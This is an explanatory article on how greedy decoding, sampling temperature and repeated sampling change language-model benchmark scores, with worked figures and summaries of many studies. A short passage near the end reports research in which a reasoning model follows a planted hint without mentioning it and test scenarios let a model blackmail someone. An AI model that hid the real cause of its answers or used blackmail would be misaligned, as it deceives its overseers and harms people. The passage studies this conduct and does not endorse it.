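| Evenly from 1/3 to 1 | 66.7% | 75% | 1/27 | 3/16 |
| Density 2(1 − p) | 33.3% | 25% | 1/18 | 3/16 |

In these examples, greedy decoding raises the score on the easier tests and lowers it on the harder one. It can also exaggerate or hide the difference between two models. If one model has p = 0.45 on every question and another has p = 0.55, their greedy scores are 0% and 100%. Models with p = 0.55 and p = 0.95 would both score 100%.

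### Why the threshold is not exact for longer answers

The threshold of 1/2 applies when there are only two possible answers and the model chooses between them in one step. With four options, the correct letter can rank first with a probability of 0.3 if the others have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2. Greedy decoding then scores 1 on a question that the model gets wrong in 70% of samples.

When the model writes out its working, the success probability p is the sum of the probabilities of all correct responses, while greedy decoding follows only one path. Suppose a model starts a word problem by writing an equation with probability 0.6 and by listing cases with probability 0.4. It then reaches the right answer with probability 0.4 after the equation and 0.95 after the list, so p is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.62. Greedy decoding starts with the equation, and if the rest is a single choice between two answers,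 it picks the wrong one. Conversely, if the chances of success were 0.6 after the equation and 0.1 after the list, greedy decoding would be right even though p would be only 0.40.

A small chance of error at each token can add up to a large gap between greedy and sampled scores. For example, a model might have to write a 100-token program in which the right token has a probability of 0.99 at every step and any other token breaks the program. Greedy decoding writes the program correctly every time, but sampling at T = 1 succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

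That gap depends heavily on the sampling settings. If a single wrong token has the remaining 0.01 probability at each step, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the success rate from 37% to 99%. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 would remove the wrong token. A comparison between greedy decoding and sampling therefore means little unless the evaluator reports the temperature and any truncation.

### The uncertainty of a test score

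Evaluators sometimes lower the temperature to make scores less noisy. Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at the lower temperature. The argument starts from the variance of a test score. If an evaluator draws n questions independently from a large pool and samples K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

[Var(p) + E(p(1 − p)) / K] / n.

Var(p) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model. E(p(1 − p)) is the variance of a single sampled answer, averaged over questions. More samples per question reduce only the second term, while more questions reduce both.

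If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/(6K). Greedy decoding removes the second term but raises the first to 1/4, the same as the total for a single sample. The table gives the resulting standard errors for a test of 500 questions.

| Method | Responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 500 | 2.2 points |
| One sample per question | 500 | 2.2 points |
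| Two samples per question | 1,000 | 1.8 points |
| Four samples per question | 2,000 | 1.6 points |
| Eight samples per question | 4,000 | 1.4 points |
| Unlimited samples | – | 1.3 points |

Repeating the greedy test does not change its standard error, because the answers stay the same apart from any rounding differences. Repeating the test with one new sample per question would give scores with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The greedy score varies less between runs, but it is no better a guide to how the model would do on other questions from the same pool.

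Extra samples per question also have diminishing returns. Going from one sample to eight cuts the standard error by about a third, and more samples cannot reduce it below 1.3 points. Adding questions, if more are available, is a better use of compute. One response to each of 1,200 questions gives the same standard error as eight responses to each of 500, with less than a third as many responses.

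For one-token answers, an evaluator with access to the probabilities doesn't need samples. Miller recommends using the probability of the correct token as the question's score, which gives the standard error in the last row of the table from one calculation per question. This doesn't work when the model writes a chain of thought before its answer. In that case, Miller recommends drawing enough samples to make the second term small compared with the first.

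The evaluator also has to average the samples for each question before calculating a standard error. Treating 4,000 answers to 500 questions as independent results would give a standard error of 0.8 points instead of 1.4.

In the example with density 2p, greedy decoding has a slightly lower standard error than a single sample, at 1.9 points compared with 2.1, because lowering the temperature changes the quantity being estimated. The expected greedy score is 8.3 points above the sampled average, and adding questions does not close that gap.

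Standard errors can be misleading on small tests under any decoding rule. They usually rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation works for tests with thousands of questions but not for small, specialised ones. For example, a model that solves all 30 problems on a mathematics contest gets an estimated standard error of zero, although it could still fail the next problem.

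### How gradual improvement can look sudden

Suppose developers train a series of increasingly large models, and the average success probability on a true-or-false test rises steadily from 0.40 to 0.60. If the questions are about equally hard for each model, the success probability p crosses the threshold of 1/2 on most of them at nearly the same model size. In the table, p is spread evenly within 0.05 of the average on the "similar" test and within 0.30 of it on the "varied" test.

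| Sampled average | Greedy score, similar questions | Greedy score, varied questions |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 33% |
| 46% | 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 54% | 90% | 57% |
| 60% | 100% | 67% |

On the similar questions, a researcher who looked only at greedy scores would see a model series go from complete failure to complete success, even though the probabilities rose by only 20 percentage points. On the varied questions, the greedy scores rise gradually because different questions cross the threshold at different times.

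In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" that were absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these sudden jumps in test scores came from how answers were scored. Exact-match scoring of arithmetic gives no credit unless the whole answer is right. If an answer has five tokens and each is right with probability q, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability q⁵. That is 3% when q is 0.5 and 59% when q is 0.9. When the researchers gave credit for partly correct answers, the scores of GPT-3 models improved much more smoothly with size. Their argument was about scoring, but greedy decoding can also cause a jump.

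Greedy scores can also miss improvement when success is very rare. If p rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 on every one-token question, the model has improved a hundredfold, but its greedy score stays at zero. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Hu and colleagues measured such small probabilities by sampling until the model gave a correct answer. Using results from smaller models, they predicted the code-writing performance of a 2.4-billion-parameter model to within 0.05%. They also found that performance on some tasks improved continuously but faster than the usual scaling formula allows.

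Some jumps remain even when the scoring gives partial credit. Du and colleagues (2024) reported that on some tasks, models scored this way stay near chance until their error at predicting text falls below a certain level. Some apparent jumps therefore come from the measurement, while others reflect a real change in the rate of improvement. A curve of greedy scores cannot distinguish the two, because it does not show whether p was rising before the threshold.

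### Song and colleagues' comparison

Song and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of the two kinds of score, testing models current in 2024 on seven benchmarks. For each question, they compared the score of one greedy response with the average score of 16 to 128 samples. The table shows three of the benchmarks. HumanEval tests programming and GSM8K tests school mathematics. AlpacaEval contains 805 open-ended requests, and its score is a length-corrected win rate decided by a model judge.

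| Model | HumanEval, greedy / sampled | GSM8K, greedy / sampled | AlpacaEval, greedy / sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.6 / 84.1 | 84.5 / 83.8 | 49.6 / 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.5 / 31.8 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 26.8 / 29.2 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 48.2 / 35.7 | 74.5 / 73.1 | 17.5 / 18.0 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 55.5 / 36.4 | 82.9 / 81.0 | 23.1 / 24.1 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 64.6 / 49.3 | 85.4 / 81.7 | 34.9 / 35.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 67.7 / 48.2 | 83.5 / 72.0 | 18.2 / 19.1 |
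| Mistral 7B | 37.8 / 25.9 | 45.9 / 42.0 | 15.4 / 13.0 |

Greedy decoding did better than sampling on HumanEval and GSM8K for every model. The gap ranged from 5.5 to 26.7 points on HumanEval, but was below 4 points on GSM8K for all models except Qwen2 7B. One wrong token can stop a program from running, which probably explains much of the difference between the two benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, sampling did slightly better for six of the seven models.

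Song and colleagues suggest that AlpacaEval differs because its requests are simpler and half of them ask for information. Their results on WildBench, which sorts real users' requests by type, partly support the idea that the task matters. On coding and debugging, Llama 3 8B scored 24.1 with greedy decoding and 16.0 with sampling, but on creative tasks it scored 42.2 and 42.4. Yi 1.5 6B showed a similar pattern. But Qwen2 7B scored about 8 points lower with sampling on creative tasks as well, so the type of task does not fully explain the differences.

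On GSM8K, greedy decoding beat sampling by 17.4 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, 26.6 points for the 1.5-billion model and 11.5 points for the 7-billion model, so the gap did not shrink steadily as models grew. An evaluator therefore can't convert greedy scores into sampled averages by subtracting a fixed amount.

Because the gap varied between models, the decoding rule also changed their order. Llama 3 8B beat Yi 1.5 6B by 10.3 points on HumanEval with greedy decoding and lost to it by 3.9 points with sampling. On GSM8K, Qwen2 7B fell from third place to fifth. Song and colleagues measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the orders are the same and −1 when one reverses the other. On GSM8K, τ was 0.714, which corresponds to three of the 21 pairs of models in the table swapping order. It was 0.778 on HumanEval and 0.916 on AlpacaEval.

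The gap between Llama 3 8B's greedy score and its average sampled score on HumanEval is too large to be due to chance. Its sampled scores had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so the average of 128 runs has a standard error of about 0.3 points. But the best and worst of those runs were 18.3 points apart, so a study that compared one greedy run with one sampled run could easily misjudge the gap.

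The main limitation is that Song and colleagues sampled at T = 1 with no truncation. Any improbable token could therefore appear in a program or calculation, and the gaps may be due more to those tokens than to any strength of greedy decoding. Karan and Du's results support this, since lowering the temperature greatly improved the HumanEval scores of all three of their models. Much of greedy decoding's advantage might disappear at the sampling settings a developer would choose for a product.

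### When greedy decoding scores higher, the same or lower

Temperature sweeps test a model at several temperatures instead of two, which shows where its score changes. Recent studies have found large drops in score on some tasks and almost none on others.

One large drop from greedy to sampled scores appears in *The Communication Bottleneck*, which tested how well language models pass on the structure of an arithmetic expression. A model turns the expression into a word problem, and a model then tries to recover the expression from the word problem alone. With Microsoft's Phi-4, the share of expressions recovered correctly fell from 35.7% under greedy decoding to 30.7% at a temperature of 0.4 and 13.9% at a temperature of 1, so most of the drop came above 0.4.

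Part of the drop came from word problems that broke the rules, for example by including mathematical symbols. The share that passed a check for such violations fell from 89.6% to 70.5%. If the problems that passed had been as easy to recover as before, accuracy would have fallen only to about 28%, so most of the loss must have come from other errors. Accuracy on expressions with five levels of nesting fell from 34.6% to 12.7%, while accuracy on those with two levels stayed between 53% and 63%. We would expect this if mistakes accumulate, because the models must describe and recover more operations in the right order when an expression is deeper.

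*Reliability Under Randomness* found almost no change for two of its three models. It tested them on short arithmetic problems and prompted them to give only the final number. Of the three, Mixtral and OLMoE are sparse models, which use only part of the network for each token, while Qwen2.5 3B is dense and uses all of it.

| Model | Greedy | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B (sparse, instruction-tuned) | 30.4% | 30.1% | 30.4% | 30.3% |
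| Qwen2.5 3B (dense, instruction-tuned) | 11.7% | 11.8% | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| OLMoE 7B (sparse, base model) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 3.8% |

The study concludes that instruction tuning, not the type of network, protects a model from the effects of temperature. Mixtral's results show that a sparse model can be stable, but the evidence about instruction tuning is weaker because it rests on one base model that answered very few questions correctly. That model's score fell from 5.8% to 3.8% on 240 questions, a loss of about five correct answers per run.

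A flat average can also have more than one explanation. If a model gives its chosen answer a probability close to 1, temperature hardly affects what it writes. But the average can also stay the same when p varies widely, as in the example with p spread evenly from 0 to 1, because the questions that score higher under greedy decoding offset those that score lower. An evaluator has to look at the results for each question to tell these cases apart. Scores on multiple-choice tests often stay flat too. Song and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Renze and Guven that found no statistically significant effect of temperatures between 0 and 1 on such tests.

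Greedy decoding scores lower than sampling when the model often ranks a wrong answer first but still gives the right one a substantial probability. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 on every true-or-false question scores 30% on average with sampling and 0% with greedy decoding. A similar effect may explain the results for Llama 3 8B on a corrected version of the MMLU knowledge test. Song and colleagues measured 47.8% with greedy decoding and 50.7% with sampling, and could not explain why this model differed from most of the others.

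Greedy decoding can also lower reasoning models' scores by causing loops that stop them from reaching an answer. DeepSeek recommends a temperature of about 0.6 for its R1 models, and the R1 distillation that Wu and colleagues tested did score higher with sampling. Some researchers still run such models greedily. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses greedy decoding throughout to study whether written reasoning shows when a model has settled on its answer. Its nine models include three R1 distillations, so its main results may not carry over to those models at a temperature of 0.6.

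For Google's Gemini 3 family, the evidence covers only the 3D programs that Gao and colleagues tested. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's programs ran successfully more often at a temperature of zero than at 2. But a temperature of 2 flattens the probabilities far more than ordinary settings do, so this result does not show that zero would beat 0.7, the setting in the main tests. Most failures in the main tests came from outdated commands for the 3D software, and lowering the temperature would not correct a model that ranks the outdated command first.

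Changing the temperature sometimes changes models' scores but not their ranking. Didenko and colleagues measured cultural values by asking models to choose between two defensible actions, and scored each model by how often it chose one side. They tested 11 of their 20 models at a second temperature, and the ranking held. It also held across languages, topics and roles, although all these changes together could move a score by more than 20% of the scale. Greedy decoding could distort such a score badly, because a model that chooses one side in 60% of samples for every scenario would choose it 100% of the time under greedy decoding.

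## How changing one early token can reveal reasoning

A model can do badly on a test under both greedy decoding and ordinary sampling, yet write correct working for many of the same questions when a program changes only the first token of each answer. Wang and Zhou (2024) showed this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* with base models, mainly PaLM-2 Large, a Google model from 2023. When given only a mathematics question, these models usually wrote an answer without working, and it was often wrong.

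### Wang and Zhou's method

The prompt contains only the question, marked "Q:", and the label "A:" for the answer. It has no worked examples and no instruction to reason.

1. The program takes the ten top-ranked tokens for the first position of the answer.
2. It makes the model begin with each of these tokens in turn and continue greedily. This produces ten responses, one of which is the ordinary greedy path.
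3. It finds the final answer in each response, for example by taking the last number, and calculates the average margin over the tokens of that answer.
4. It returns the answer with the largest average margin.

For the response that starts with the k-th token, the score in step 3 is

Δₖ = (1/n) × Σₜ [p₁(t) − p₂(t)],

where the sum runs over the n tokens of the answer, and p₁(t) and p₂(t) are the probabilities of the first-ranked and second-ranked tokens at position t. The score ignores everything before the answer, so a response with a very improbable opening can still win.

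One GSM8K question asks for the price of 16 glasses when a glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of that. The correct answer is $64, for eight glasses at $5 and eight at $3. The table shows five of PaLM-2 Large's ten responses.

| Rank of first token | What the model writes | Answer | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | The price alone | $60 | 0.029 |
| 2 | The number alone | $60 | 0.058 |
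| 3 | One sentence giving the price | $60 | 0.058 |
| 8 | One sentence giving the price | $60 | 0.032 |
| 10 | Working: 16 × 5 = 80, less 40% of the price of 8 glasses | $64 | 0.994 |

A majority vote over these responses would choose $60. Choosing the response with the largest margin selects the only one that shows its working, because once the model has written 80 − 16, the next number is almost certain. Wang and Zhou checked the first 100 GSM8K questions by hand and found that 88% of the responses with the largest margin showed working.

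### Results, and why sampling missed the same responses

| Method | PaLM-2 Large, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 34.8% | 9.9% |
| Majority vote over ten samples | 40.6% | 12.9% |
| Ten forced first tokens, largest margin | 63.2% | 25.1% |

Wang and Zhou also asked models whether various celebrities were born in an even or an odd year. PaLM-2 Large scored 57% with greedy decoding, close to guessing, and 95% with the new method. For Nicolas Cage, its greedy answer was "odd", but some lower-ranked first tokens led it to write the year 1964 and then "even". Mistral-7B's score rose from 35% to 66%. Mistral-7B did not always give the correct birth year, so Wang and Zhou marked its answers against the year it gave when asked for it separately.

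With only two possible answers, ten responses will nearly always include the right one, so its presence shows nothing about the model. The evidence is how often selecting by margin picked the right answer.

Ordinary sampling missed most of the responses that showed working because the first token rarely varied. If the tenth-ranked token has a probability of 0.2%, only about 2% of ten-sample sets will include a response that starts with it. Single samples from Mistral-7B did worse than greedy decoding, with 7.5% correct at a temperature of 0.7 and 6.4% under top-p sampling.

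In *GCoT-Decoding*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 GSM8K questions that a model had answered wrongly with greedy decoding. Starting with the second-ranked token gave the right answer to 8 of them, the third-ranked to 2, the fifth-ranked to 23 and the tenth-ranked to 44. The researchers also repeated Wang and Zhou's method on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 17.9% with greedy decoding, 28.5% with a majority vote over samples and 36.3% with forced first tokens.

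Choosing the most probable of the ten responses does not work either. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, PaLM-2 Large scored 44% with greedy decoding, 37% when the response with the highest total probability was chosen, and 72% when the choice was made by margin. As with the empty translations described earlier, total probability favours short responses, which here are often bare numbers without working. Averaging the log-probability per token removes this bias, but raised the score only to 51%. With 100 questions, the drop from 44% to 37% could be due to chance, but the margin rule's lead is too large to explain that way.

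### Could the model reason all along?

Wang and Zhou conclude that base models can already reason, but that greedy decoding hides this ability. Their method adds no training and no facts about the question, so the correct working must come from the model's own probabilities. PaLM-2 Large's greedy score of 34.8% was therefore poor evidence that it could not solve the remaining questions.

But the model scored 63.2% with the help of a search over ten openings and a rule for choosing among them. With greedy decoding, it would still have given the wrong price for the glasses. The rule also depends on finding the answer tokens correctly. When Luo and colleagues took the answer from a continuation of "So the answer is:" instead of the last number, the gains on two mathematics tests often nearly disappeared.

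The method also helped less on some artificial tasks, which Wang and Zhou made harder in steps. The table gives PaLM-2 Large's scores.

| Task | Greedy | Forced first tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through 2 possible flips | 70% | 94% |
| Tracking a coin through 3 possible flips | 53% | 57% |
| Tracking a coin through 4 possible flips | 48% | 55% |
| Arithmetic, easiest expressions | 39% | 56% |
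| Arithmetic, hardest expressions | 0% | 16% |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 58.8% | 58.0% |

With three or more flips, the scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model wrote out the steps but lost track of the coin. In arithmetic, it tended to calculate from left to right instead of following the correct order of operations. Wang and Zhou found that the ten responses usually included correct working when a problem took one or two steps, but that correct working became hard to find at three or more. Changing the first token can bring out a procedure that the model carries out reliably, but it does not correct a faulty one.

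A prompt can have a similar effect. When Wang and Zhou added a general instruction to reason step by step, PaLM-2 Large scored 75.1% on GSM8K with a single response, higher than it scored with ten responses using forced tokens. Mistral-7B scored 17.5%, below its 25.1% with forced tokens. Combining the prompt with forced tokens, and adding up the margins of responses with the same answer, raised the scores to 87.0% for PaLM-2 Large and 48.4% for Mistral-7B.

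Wang and Zhou prefer their method as a test of a model's own abilities because prompts can contain human knowledge about how to solve a task. This is a fair objection to prompts with worked examples, which often showed the model what procedure to follow on the artificial tasks. It applies less to a general instruction to reason, which contains no mathematics. For PaLM-2 Large, both methods support the conclusion that the model could solve many school mathematics problems if something made it write out the working first.

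### Tokens that decide the answer later in a response

The decisive choice may come well after the first token. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, searched for such choices in greedy responses from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. At each position, the program kept the text up to that point and tried every next token with a probability of at least 5%. It sampled 30 completions for each of these tokens, and a second model extracted the final answers. The estimated probability of ending at answer a, as seen from position t, is

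Pₜ(a) = Σ_w p(w) × P(a | w),

where p(w) is the probability of token w at that position and P(a | w) is the estimated chance of reaching answer a after it. A sudden, lasting change in these probabilities marks what Bigelow and colleagues call a forking token.

In one example, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the greedy response named Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. From then on, nearly every completion gave Mia Sara as the final answer. Replacing that token with "Robin" completely changed the likely answers. Confidence was about 40% at the first token and almost 100% at the last. A wide margin on the answer tokens can therefore show only that the answer follows from the preceding text, which is a weakness in Wang and Zhou's selection rule.

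In a physics question, the model wrote an equation whose value was 8.9, the correct answer. It then gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" 29%, and the greedy response continued with 9.8, the familiar figure for gravity on Earth. Some forks were harder to explain, such as one in a GSM8K question where the likely answer changed with an opening bracket that the solution didn't need.

| Task | Responses with at least one sudden change |
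|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| MMLU, academic and professional knowledge | 43% |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| AQuA, mathematics with answer options | 30% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 27% |
| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% |
| Tracking a coin | 0% |

Most responses on most tasks had no detectable fork. The estimates are noisier than expected from 30 completions, because Bigelow and colleagues weighted each completion by its probability. Sampling already produces probable completions more often, so the weighting counts probability twice and can let a few completions dominate the result. The analysis also used about a million tokens per response, which limited most tasks to 30 questions.

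### Finding uncertain tokens with entropy

A cheaper method is to look for steps where the next-token distribution is spread out. Its entropy is

H = −Σᵥ p(v) ln p(v),

which is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens have half each. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured it for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. Just over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01. Only 20% were above 0.672, roughly the entropy of a 60–40 choice between two tokens. Words such as "however", "suppose" and "wait" often had high entropy, while word endings and parts of formulas had low entropy.

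They then set the temperature separately for the two groups. Lowering it only for the high-entropy 20% reduced AIME scores more than lowering it only for the rest. Always taking the top token therefore probably has little effect on accuracy at most steps and reduces it mainly at the uncertain ones.

A token choice can have high entropy without affecting the answer. If ten synonyms are equally likely, the entropy is 2.30, but the answer may be the same whichever one the model picks. A choice between a sound method with probability 0.9 and a flawed one with probability 0.1 has an entropy of only 0.33, though it may decide the answer. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives "company" and "company's" as an example of a harmless high-entropy choice, and tests candidate tokens by substituting them and generating the rest of the response. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement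 Learning* (2025) found that most tokens involved in planning had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were involved in planning. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) proves that the positions ranked highest by total entropy can be completely different from those ranked highest by uncertainty about content.

Entropy can also stay high for several tokens after a decision, so Zhou and colleagues look for increases in entropy instead. An evaluator can use any of these measures to choose where to resample, but has to generate the alternatives to learn whether the answer changes.

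### Whether the effects persist in models trained to reason

Changing the first token helps less after further training, because the model is more likely to write out its working anyway. On GSM8K, Wang and Zhou's method added 15.2 points for the base version of Mistral-7B and 7.0 for the instruction-tuned version. In the more recent experiment described earlier, forcing lower-ranked first tokens hardly changed the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B.

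Uncertain choices remain later in the response. When Wang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning, about 87% of the positions in the top 20% for entropy were still in that group afterwards. In a small sample of 2,048 tokens from mathematics problems, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 70% of the change reinforcement learning made to the model's probabilities. This training seems mainly to change which option the model prefers where it was already uncertain.

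In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how each sentence in a reasoning model's response affects its final answer. Using a 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, they sampled 100 continuations from the start of each sentence. They then compared the final answers when the model wrote the original sentence with those when it wrote a sentence with a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the answers more than sentences that calculated or recalled a fact. An essential calculation may still have little measured effect, because the plan before it already makes it almost inevitable. The model solved each of the ten problems 25% to 75% of the time, so the results do not show how often a single sentence matters on problems it nearly always gets right.

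Early mistakes are also hard to undo. Liao, Chen and colleagues (*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, 2025) stopped a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 after its first approach to each AIME problem and asked for an answer. When this early answer was wrong, the full response was about 40 percentage points less likely to be correct than when the early answer was right. Harder problems could cause both errors, but the gap was still 33 points on the easier problems.

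In a more direct test, Liao and colleagues started the reasoning with either a correct solution or the same solution with its final number changed by 1 or 10. The change cut accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% for the distilled model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B. But reasoning doesn't usually begin with a nearly complete solution that has one wrong number. On a separate benchmark of flawed first steps, the largest accuracy loss among eight reasoning models was 11.4%.

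Some failed responses could still have reached the right answer if the model had continued differently from just before the first error. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, studied a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation and used a second model to find where each response first went wrong. More than 85% of these errors came in the first 30% of the response. This figure partly depends on how much the model wrote after the error, since a longer ending puts the same error earlier in percentage terms. When the researchers sampled new continuations from the last valid step, more than 20% of the failed responses had at least one that reached the right answer. For the rest, no sampled continuation succeeded, either because the model lacked the ability or because the researchers may have drawn too few samples.

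Resampling late in a response often doesn't change the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models often move from changing guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping at that step shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on accuracy.

In other cases, no single step decides the answer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong option. They chose 40 responses that followed the hint without mentioning it, copied the opening sentences of each into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. As they copied more sentences, the share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, so changing one token would probably not have revealed that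 the hint caused the answer.

Macar and colleagues also compared two ways of changing a model's reasoning in scenarios where it could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Inserting sentences written by hand or copied from other responses had little effect on the final decision. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced when resampled had much larger effects, sometimes eliminating the blackmail or reporting. An evaluator who inserts text that a model would rarely produce may therefore misjudge what would happen if the model produced similar text during ordinary sampling.

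## Repeated sampling and what counts as a capability

Greedy decoding gives a model one attempt at each question, while repeated sampling gives it many. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. A model can have a high pass@k on questions it gets wrong under greedy decoding, and researchers disagree about whether this means the model can solve them.

### Pass@k and how to estimate it

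Let p again be the chance that one sampled response is correct, so each sample fails with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose each sampled response has a 2% chance of being correct (p = 0.02). The greedy answer will often be wrong, since wrong responses make up 98% of the output distribution. But the chance of at least one correct response is 18% with 10 samples, 51% with 35 and 87% with 100.

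Evaluators don't know p, so they draw n samples and count the number c that are correct. Putting c/n in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average. For example, if p = 0.5, the true pass@2 is 0.75. Two samples contain zero, one or two correct responses with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the formula then gives 0, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.625. The standard estimator, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), removes this bias:

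pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct response. In the example, the estimator gives 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.75. With 2 correct responses among 100 samples, it puts pass@10 at 19%. The average of pass@k over all the questions in a benchmark is called coverage.

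### How coverage grows with more samples

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per question. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems from GitHub, they gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each problem. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt, and 56% with at least one of 250 attempts. The best system at the time, which used stronger models, solved 43% with one attempt.

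If p had been 0.159 for every problem, 250 attempts would almost certainly have solved them all. They solved just over half, so p must have been far below the average for many problems. This variation in p also explains why coverage grows so slowly.

For one question, the chance that every sample fails, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially, because each extra sample multiplies it by the same factor. Averaged over a benchmark, the unsolved share often falls only as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace this to the questions with very small p. After k samples, a model has probably solved the questions with p well above 1/k, and most of those left have p near or below 1/k. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of questions with p below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b). For large k, the unsolved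 share follows the same power law. In the simplest case, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the unsolved share is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1).

The table compares the unsolved share for three sets of questions.

| How p varies | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 for every question | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| Evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
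| Density 0.35 × p^(−0.65) | 74% | 39% | 18% | 8% |

The last row uses b = 0.35, a typical value from Levi (2024), *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, which fitted a similar model to Brown and colleagues' data. At this value, ten times as many samples cut the unsolved share by a little more than half. Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on 128 mathematics problems and found that the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, while the average over all of them followed a power law.

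A question with p = 0 stays unsolved however many samples the evaluator draws. Levi's formula therefore includes a maximum coverage that can be below 100%. A test that stops at 250 samples cannot distinguish a question with p = 0 from one with p = 1 in 100,000.

The models in these studies are now old, but Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, found large gains from repeated attempts with newer ones. They tested the base version of Google's Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, where a model must find and buy products in a simulated shop. In 128 attempts at each task, it completed 87.6% of the tasks at least once but none of them every time.

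### From a greedy failure to "the model cannot do it"

An evaluator who concludes from a wrong greedy answer that a model cannot solve a question relies on four premises.

1. The greedy response was marked wrong.
2. The mark reflects the model's answer, and not a length limit, a loop or a scoring error.
3. If the model could solve the question with this prompt, its greedy response would be right.
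4. If the model could solve the question under any suitable conditions, it could solve it with this prompt.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. The second is the easiest to check, by reading the response. It was false under Verma's 8-token limit and for some of the looping Phi-4 responses.

The third premise is false when p = 0.02 and the greedy answer is wrong, since 100 samples would probably include a correct response. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K questions that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong under greedy decoding and right after further training. Before that training, 64 samples per question included at least one correct answer to each of the 29, and 23.5% of single samples were correct. Because these were all questions that training had fixed, the result does not mean that sampling would solve every question with a wrong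 greedy answer.

The fourth premise can fail even when the evaluator draws many samples. Oh and colleagues gave eight base models a simple system prompt and a more forgiving format for using software tools. On BFCL, a test of tool use, average coverage with 32 attempts rose from 15% to 49%. An evaluator using the original set-up could have drawn 32 samples per task and still greatly underestimated these models.

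### From one success to "the model can do it"

Conversely, it is also unsafe to infer a capability from one correct response among many. A program that picks one of four options at random, without using the question, has a pass@10 of 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%.

Guessing can raise scores even when a question has no listed options. Every answer on the AIME, a mathematics contest, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guesses would have a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1024 of 64%. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, Pythia-160M, a very small model, went from 0.27% on MATH problems with one sample to 57% with 10,000. No Pythia model solved any of the programming problems in CodeContests. They suggest that the models had seen too little code in training. Guessing may also explain part of the difference between MATH and CodeContests, because many MATH answers are short numbers, while a program has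 to pass a set of tests.

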